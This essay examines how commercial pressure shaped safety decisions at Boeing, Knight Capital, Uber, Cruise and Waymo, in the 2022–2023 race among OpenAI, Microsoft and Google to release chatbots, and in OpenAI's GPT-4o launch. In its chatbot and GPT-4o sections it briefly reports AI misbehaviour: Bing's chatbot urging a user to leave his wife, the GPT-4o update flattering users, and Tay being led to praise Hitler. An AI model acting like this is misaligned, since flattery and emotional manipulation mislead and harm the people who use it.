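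Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But evidence from outside the committee supports its central finding. In 2021 Boeing admitted to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. A Justice Department official said that employees had chosen "profit over candor" by concealing information from the FAA, according to NPR's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Over 737 Max Fraud* (2021).

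Airlines and pilots also made mistakes. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, and the next crew to fly the aircraft did not know about it. All 189 people on that flight died. Better reporting might have saved them, but the crew should already have been told about a system that could put the aircraft into a dive.

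Boeing and the FAA also had a chance to learn from the first crash, but they acted too slowly. Their first advisories to pilots did not name MCAS. In January 2019 Boeing still said that MCAS did not affect flight safety or the skills pilots needed, and recommended only that pilots read printed material about it. A draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the rules. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

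### Who paid for the MAX

The two crashes killed 346 people on board. Boeing's first settlement with the Justice Department came to over $2.5 billion, but most of it went to airlines. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* breaks down the 2021 figure, and Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks down the 2025 figure.

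| Payment | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty or fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines that had bought the MAX | $1.77 billion | None listed |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes | None listed | $455 million |

The two funds for families come to about $2.7 million for each person killed, not counting what Boeing paid in private lawsuits. Some of those suits are still in progress. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes a third federal jury trial over damages from the second crash.

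Boeing needed the second agreement because the Justice Department decided it had broken the first. In January 2024, two days before the first agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. After the department found that it had not met its obligations, Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected that plea deal, and in May 2025 the department offered to drop the charge instead (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The judge approved the dismissal that November, although he thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety. Appeals judges upheld his decision in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

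Boeing lost far more from the grounding and its consequences than from criminal penalties. By January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. The rating agency Moody's had estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per aircraft, so the crashes cost Boeing the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft. The Southwest clause could have cost Boeing at most about 2 per cent of the $19 billion. Even a company that cared only about profit would have done better to tell the FAA about MCAS and pay for the training.

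Boeing bore a large part of the financial harm and still did not prevent it, which does not fit the simplest explanation, that a firm takes risks because other people will bear the harm. More likely, its managers compared a definite cost, written into a contract, with an accident they thought very unlikely. The people who made the decisions also had different incentives from the company as a whole. They received stock and awards for meeting the schedule and keeping training short, years before the crashes cost Boeing anything. Economic models that treat a firm as a single decision-maker leave out this difference.

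### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, approved a new programme for small investors' orders on the New York Stock Exchange. The programme would open on 1 August, and Knight needed new software by then so that its customers could take part. It began installing the software on 27 July, three trading days before the opening.

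The new software went into a router, a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure developed in several steps:

1. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, "Power Peg", in 2003, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
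3. The 2012 software reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
4. A technician updated only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written rule that a second person should check, and nobody noticed.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost more than $460 million.

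From about 8 a.m., before trading began, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read messages of that type. Once trading began, they left the router connected to the market while they looked for the fault. They also removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

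Knight bore most of the loss. The SEC fined it $12 million, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. That was less than 3 per cent of what it had lost in trading. Eleven months after the failure, its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Much of Knight's loss was somebody else's gain, so the damage to the economy as a whole was probably smaller than the damage to Knight.

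In the release-time formula, Knight's share of the harm was close to 100 per cent, or even above it. That should have been a strong incentive to test, but liability cannot make a company foresee an accident, and Knight had not recognised the risk. The previous October, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

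The deadline is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it first appears. The SEC blamed the lack of written procedures, automatic limits and an emergency plan, not the opening date, and most of these gaps were older than the new programme. It also found that a second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Checking eight servers would hardly have delayed the launch. A fixed date may have made staff less careful, but the SEC's findings do not establish this.

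### Uber's test car in Arizona

Carmakers and technology companies began testing driverless cars on public roads years before they could sell rides in them, and the tests put bystanders at risk. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. She was not an Uber customer and had not agreed to take part in a test.

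Uber wanted to run a taxi service without paying drivers, and Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, was ahead. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's team had been preparing a demonstration ride for the company's new chief executive and hoped to win approval for a driverless service in Arizona by the end of the year. Uber had set these goals itself, without a contract or regulator requiring them.

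The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed its response by one second, a pause Uber had added to prevent violent braking at false alarms.

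Uber had also removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering. In late 2017 it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The operator in the car that crashed was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager at the time. The role of the race with Waymo is less clear, because using fewer operators also saved money and Uber could have neglected safety even without pressure to move quickly.

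Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Most of the legal blame fell on her, an employee, although Uber had designed the test in a way that made her failure possible. Uber stopped its tests in Arizona, and in December 2020 agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

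### Cruise and what it did not tell regulators

General Motors (GM) told investors in 2021 that Cruise, its self-driving company, could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. Meanwhile, Cruise was losing more than $700 million a quarter. On 10 August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials who said stalled cars had blocked emergency vehicles. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its active fleet.

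On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. A human driver might also have been unable to avoid the first impact, but a fault in Cruise's system caused the dragging.

Cruise's first public statements described the human driver's role but not the dragging. The next day its staff met regulators and tried to show them a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and Cruise also left it out of its first written report to the federal road safety agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings.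 The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive. It later paid $1.5 million to the road safety agency and $500,000 in a criminal case over the false report. These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had invested. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, saying that expanding it would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

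Boeing and Cruise both withheld information from a regulator when disclosing it could have limited what they were allowed to sell. Boeing concealed the information for years, and Cruise did so for about three weeks. The California DMV was able to withdraw Cruise's permit immediately, which was a much stronger penalty than either fine because it shut down Cruise's business in the state before any court had ruled.

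### Whether caution paid for Waymo

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and is now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. It received the same permission in San Francisco on the same day as Cruise, but kept a waiting list there until June 2024. It then expanded to Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In February 2026 it reported about 400,000 paid rides a week and raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion.

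The best published data suggest that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians, than human drivers would have had on the same types of road in the same cities. Waymo employees wrote the study, but they used crash reports that companies must file by law and that other researchers can check. The data are too limited to compare deaths, because the United States has about one road death per 80 million miles driven, and average human drivers might have had none in 56.7 million.

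Waymo issued at least four software recalls between February 2024 and December 2025, after its cars hit a towed truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains, and illegally passed stopped school buses. The last recall covered about 3,000 cars. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal officials opened an investigation. None of these events ended the service. A software recall updates every car and costs little, which makes it easier for a company to admit a fault.

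Three companies are too few to establish that Waymo succeeded because it was careful and its rivals failed because they hurried. Waymo had also planned to expand faster than it did. In 2018 it announced plans to buy up to 82,000 vehicles from two carmakers, many times the number it had on the road seven years later. Some of what now looks like caution was due to the difficulty of making the technology work.

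Waymo also had a parent company that could afford to wait. Alphabet earns enormous profits from advertising and paid for years of development before Waymo had much revenue. It does not publish Waymo's profit or loss, but the group of smaller businesses that includes Waymo still loses billions of dollars a year. GM was patient with Cruise too, but it was also paying for a shift to electric cars, and Cruise's losses mattered more to its finances. A developer with a rich parent may therefore be able to test for longer than one that must keep raising money, even if both face the same competition.

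Luck also played a part, since a pedestrian could have been thrown in front of a Waymo car instead. The evidence is strongest for being candid with regulators, because Cruise might have kept its permits if it had told them about the dragging on the first day. The cases support a narrower claim about speed, which is that Waymo expanded more slowly without losing the market, because the rivals that might have taken it withdrew. If Cruise had avoided a serious accident for another two years, Waymo's slower expansion might have looked like a mistake.

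### The Ford Pinto

Writers on corporate safety often place the Ford Pinto beside these cases. Ford launched this small car in 1970 with a fuel tank that could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the car, and so left it alone. The evidence is a memo from 1973 with the following figures:

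- Safety improvements at $11 a vehicle for 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million.
- Preventing 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and the loss of 2,100 vehicles at $700 each would be worth about $49.5 million.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, disputed this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for the federal road safety agency, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It covered cars and light trucks from every manufacturer, and was not about the Pinto or rear-end collisions. The $200,000 value for a life was the agency's estimate of what a death costs society, not what Ford expected to pay in court. Ford also wrote the memo years after it had designed the Pinto, so the memo cannot explain the design.

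Schwartz also questioned how dangerous the car was. The magazine article that made the case famous in 1977 claimed at least 500 burn deaths, while the agency counted 27 deaths from fires after rear-end collisions. When all fatal accidents are counted, the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars of its time. Schwartz still found some fault with Ford, which knew of inexpensive ways to make the tank safer and did not use them. A jury in 1978 held the company liable for a severe burn injury and a death.

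The Pinto may therefore be an example of a company choosing a lower price over a safer design, but the famous memo that many retellings depend on does not show Ford making that choice. The 737 MAX is much better evidence of how a commercial promise can affect safety, even though nobody at Boeing is known to have put a price on the passengers' lives. Boeing's contract with Southwest, the simulator result and the plan to play down MCAS all concern the aircraft that crashed.

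## ChatGPT and the responses of Microsoft and Google, 2022–2023

Google had a working chatbot by 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its executives repeatedly decided not to offer it to the public. OpenAI's success made waiting look commercially risky. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft and Google had both released chatbots despite warnings from some of their staff.

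### Why Google held back LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Google described it in a 2020 research paper under its first name, Meena. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, but executives refused because they thought it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented two prerecorded LaMDA conversations at a company conference in May 2021, but the public still could not try it. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Fox Business, Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not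 promise them a release. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

Google again considered a release in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, says the company dropped the plan because of the controversy over his claim that LaMDA was sentient, a claim Google rejects. That August, the company launched AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its newest models. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that the app would open gradually to small groups of US users. They could use only a limited version of LaMDA.

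Google was cautious partly for reasons of safety and reputation. LaMDA sometimes made things up, such as restaurants that did not exist. Executives also remembered Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In 2016, users got it to praise Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it less than a day after its release.

Google also had commercial reasons for caution. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022, and a chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explained that a chatbot could also make Google liable for a harmful or plagiarised answer. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked at Google at the time, says in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*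 that about half the people there thought LaMDA would never be safe and would undermine the search business.

The cost of a month's delay, c in the release-time formula, was therefore close to zero for Google and perhaps negative. No rival had a popular chatbot, and a launch might have reduced Google's own advertising revenue. A company in that position has good commercial reasons to wait even if it cares little about safety. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, told the Washington Post she thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. But Google also lost two of its leading chatbot researchers because of its caution.

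OpenAI had less to lose from a bad launch because it had no search business to protect. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* pointed out in January 2023 that start-ups risk much less money and reputation than large companies. A Google employee told the Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for".

### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", a label that warned users to expect faults. More than a million people used it in the first five days, and by the following spring it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

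Meta, Facebook's parent company, had released a similar chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT, but few people took an interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". Blenderbot changed the subject, for example, when users asked about religion. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific research, but withdrew it after three days because critics found its answers inaccurate and sometimes biased.

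LeCun said that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary". He worked for a competitor, but Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, similarly told the Washington Post that its technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. Google and Meta mainly learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot that would discuss almost anything, and would keep using it even though it often got facts wrong.

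Riedl thought OpenAI's one real advantage was that it had spent two years collecting users' ratings of its models' answers and training on them. Shazeer said that when Character.AI first used such feedback, engagement rose by more than 30 per cent. If that is typical, a company that launches early gains data as well as customers, so its competitors lose more by waiting.

### Google speeds up its reviews

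At a staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that Pichai also defended a conservative approach.

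That policy did not last the month. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) cites New York Times reporting that Google's leaders had declared a "code red" and that one executive called the response to chatbots "make or break". According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), the whole company's agenda changed in nine days, and Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Boeing had taken months to respond to the A320neo, and did so after a major customer had threatened to leave. Google acted on a forecast, when it had not yet lost any significant business to ChatGPT.

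Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to get the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of new products, to go along with the decision. Jen Gennai, who directed the company's Responsible Innovation group, attended one of his meetings with the council. In a recording of her later describing the meeting to her staff, she quotes Walker as saying, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." He told the executives to fast-track AI projects, though some said they would keep to their safety standards. The New York Times reported this in an April 2023 article, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

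Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms, and lowered at least one standard. It scores products in several categories before release. In December, Gennai told her group that products must still score 100 per cent on child safety, but that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Staff might otherwise have aimed for 99 per cent. Employees said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive faults in anything the company called an "experiment". These details come from a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, which also appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

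### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft began its own plan before ChatGPT existed. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in the summer of 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried a new OpenAI model and decided it would transform web search. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion, according to Fortune (2023). On 7 February it launched a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology.

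Nadella explained the economics that day in an interview with Patel, *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*. Bing was already profitable but had a small market share, so each new user would add to Microsoft's profit. Google, he said, would have to protect "every user and all the gross margin". He called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped it would "come out and show that they can dance". He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

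The simplest race models treat competitors as alike, so they leave out the case Nadella was describing. A chatbot's answer takes more computing power than an ordinary search result and may leave less room for advertisements. If all search engines adopted chatbots, Google would pay that cost on nearly the whole market and Microsoft on a few per cent of it. Microsoft could therefore gain from making search less profitable, provided it took some of Google's users.

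In a CNBC interview (Fortt, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*), Nadella said that AI products need feedback from users, so "it's important not to be in a lab", but that developers must also release them safely and think about safety from the start. Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, was much blunter in an internal email the following month. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems the company could fix later. He believed that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". The email shows one senior manager's view and doesn't prove that Microsoft adopted it.

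Within days, users reported inaccurate, hostile and disturbing replies from Bing. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Such replies tended to come in long conversations. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It relaxed the limits soon afterwards.

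### The error in Google's demonstration

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. Bard used LaMDA, the model Google had been withholding. A promotional video showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system; another telescope had taken one in 2004.

On 8 February, as journalists noticed Bard's mistake, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 per cent and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Microsoft's shares rose by 3 per cent, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. Investors can't have been reacting only to inaccuracy, because Microsoft's demonstration of Bing had also contained factual errors. They probably took Bard's mistake as a sign that Google was behind and that its search profits were less safe than they had thought.

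A fall of that size could have led Google either to check its products more carefully or to catch up faster. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, six weeks after the fall and 111 days after ChatGPT's release, and again called it an experiment. It said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. Quartz reports that Google had given its staff 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

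### Warnings from staff

Employees at both companies had objected before the launches, and some of Microsoft's continued to do so afterwards.

| When and where | What staff warned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022, Microsoft | The planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking | Launched it in February 2023 |
| February 2023, Google | "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed | Went on preparing the launch |
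| After the Bing launch, Microsoft | Users could come to depend on the chatbot, or believe it was human | Laid off the rest of the ethics team that had raised this, in mid-March |
| March 2023, Google | Two reviewers recommended blocking Bard because it was not ready | Launched it that month |

Microsoft had already moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. When Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, its responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance.

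Accounts differ on what happened to the reviewers' report on Bard. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai deleted the recommendation to block the release and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

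Even by Gennai's account, a group that included the heads of product decided whether to accept the risk, and the people who had assessed it had no say. Google called Bard an experiment and presented this as a precaution, but the label also gave the company a reason to disregard its reviewers' recommendation.

Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed employees, some of whom may have been angry about losing an argument or a job. But the reporters also saw internal documents, and Gennai's replies confirm that her team's assessment went to senior leaders, who proceeded. Other Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. There is good evidence that Google shortened its reviews, but not of how much, because neither newspaper reported how long a typical review took before and after December 2022.

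### Whether the haste caused harm

Harm caused by the companies' haste is much harder to establish. One Google employee found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and another found that its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg reported these as test results and did not report that anyone had been hurt by following such advice.

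Bing's replies upset some users, and both chatbots gave people false information. The broader effects that staff feared, such as disinformation and emotional dependence, would be spread across many people and hard to trace to one product. The lack of documented cases from 2023 is therefore only weak evidence that the launches were harmless.

Waiting would also not have prevented every fault. In April 2023 Pichai said in a television interview that nobody in the field had solved "hallucination", the tendency of language models to invent facts (quoted in Murray, 2023). Google knew about this fault when it released Bard, and a few more months of testing would mostly have confirmed it. In the formula, k was very low for false answers. A longer delay would have protected users only if Google had waited until its researchers found a remedy, which could have taken years.

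Microsoft reduced Bing's hostile replies within ten days by limiting the length of conversations, which required no new research. If testers had held more long conversations before the launch, Microsoft could probably have introduced the limit on the first day. This is the clearest case from these months in which a little more testing might have prevented harm to users, although the harm was small.

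### What happened to the companies afterwards

Microsoft gained almost nothing in search by launching before Google. Testifying in the US government's antitrust case against Google in October 2023, Nadella admitted that even ChatGPT had not helped Bing's market share (Naishadham, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*). He described his confidence in February as "exuberance" about perhaps raising Bing's share from 3 to 3.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) pointed out that he had a motive to play down Bing's performance, because a successful Bing would have weakened the case against Google. But it also reported that Bing had gained no share despite offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for free.

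The investment in OpenAI served Microsoft better than the chatbot did. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models to other businesses. Microsoft would have had most of these benefits even if Bing's chatbot had come out after Bard. Later that month Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, judged that the gamble seemed to be working out well.

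OpenAI probably gained the most from being first. ChatGPT made the little-known research company famous, and in November 2026 OpenAI still had one of the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's index. But some of OpenAI's success also came from GPT-4's year-long lead.

Google recovered from its late start. In February 2023 Pichai reminded employees that some of the company's most successful products were not the first of their kind. By early 2025 its Gemini models, which had replaced Bard, were among the top-ranked chatbots in public comparisons. In May 2026 a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT in relevance and usefulness. By Google's own count, Gemini had 900 million regular users, more than twice as many as a year before. Google had built AI into all of its most important products, which billions of people already used.

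Google could offer a late product to its existing users and pay for years of catching up out of advertising profits, but other latecomers had no such advantages. Suleyman left Google and co-founded Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion and built its own cluster of 22,000 advanced chips. By the time it released its chatbot, he said, OpenAI had "exploded" and "all bets were off". He joined Microsoft in early 2024. Schillace's belief that the first company wins in the long run was wrong about Google, but it may be closer to the truth for a start-up that has to win every customer from nothing.

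Carelessness did little lasting commercial damage to either large company. In 2024 Google added AI-written answers to its search page, which also contained embarrassingly bad information, but two years later its position was stronger than before. The heaviest penalty for any of these mistakes was the $100 billion fall in February 2023, which probably owed more to fear that Google was losing the race than to the mistake itself. Looking back on these launches, a manager at Google or Microsoft would have found little financial reason to test the next product for longer.

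## GPT-4o: a launch in May 2024 and an update in April 2025

For more than a year, GPT-4o was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, a day before a Google conference, and left its staff about a week for an important set of safety tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered users. It chose to release the update because users in a trial had liked it. Some staff had misgivings both times, and at the launch they wanted more time. Lack of time does not seem to have been the problem with the update. A few more weeks of the same tests would probably not have helped, because none of them measured flattery.

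### A launch date set by Google's calendar

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, knowing that Google planned to announce new AI features and preview a similar model at its developer conference the next day. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites people familiar with the launch who said that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google.

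GPT-4o was also OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, under which staff rate how much a model could contribute to catastrophic harm. The framework then covered four dangers, including persuasion and help with biological weapons, each rated low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower on all four with its safeguards in place.

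In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety staff asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not change.

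OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough for the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach. His team had held rehearsals for weeks and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested.

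The fallback plan is the best point in OpenAI's defence, because it meant a bad result could still change what the company released. But it could only help with problems that testers could find in a week, and the team had already warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI also said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, which is hard to reconcile with a party planned before the tests and a date that the chief technology officer would not move.

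The release-time formula assumes that every month of delay costs the same, which doesn't fit a launch date like this one. Moving the launch from 13 to 15 May would have lost OpenAI most of the benefit of announcing first, while a further delay to mid-June would have lost it comparatively little more. A company in this position has a strong reason to keep the date but much less reason to hurry once it has missed it.

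### What OpenAI tested, and for how long

The week in May was only part of GPT-4o's testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June, starting two months before the launch and finishing six weeks after it. In the last phase, 65 of them tested voice conversations on a phone. OpenAI had held back some audio and video features at the launch to continue its safety work, so the later tests partly reflect a staged release. But OpenAI did not publish the system card until 8 August, almost three months after people started using the model.

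OpenAI rated GPT-4o low on three of the four dangers and "borderline medium" on persuasion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that after the launch a safety researcher found signs that the model's persuasion rating should be high, which would have barred its release. OpenAI said the method used in those later tests was flawed. Outsiders could not settle the dispute without the test data. The company also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, but this is weak evidence about persuasion, since people persuaded of a false belief seldom report it.

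In April 2025 OpenAI downgraded persuasion as a risk category. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher from outside the company thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to test for before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Both had a point, since persuasion is hard to measure, but within weeks OpenAI had to withdraw an update that too readily told users what they wanted to hear.

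### Shorter tests for later models

The pressure to release OpenAI's next major model, o1, came mainly from investors. OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed for a release almost as soon as training had finished, because he wanted to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of Murati's teams thought o1 was not ready, but Altman overruled them. OpenAI released a preview version in September 2024, while its post-training team was still refining the model, work it normally finishes before a release. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, disputed this account, saying that the company had tested o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

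In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days to assess a new model. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days to assess a model called o3, compared with the six months they had spent on GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless".

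The testers also complained about which models were tested. OpenAI had promised to check whether specialised training could make its models more useful for misuse, such as developing a biological weapon. Such checks are expensive because they need custom data and outside experts, and The Decoder relays that OpenAI had performed them only on older, less capable models. Testers sometimes received a "checkpoint", a version of a model that developers were still changing. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

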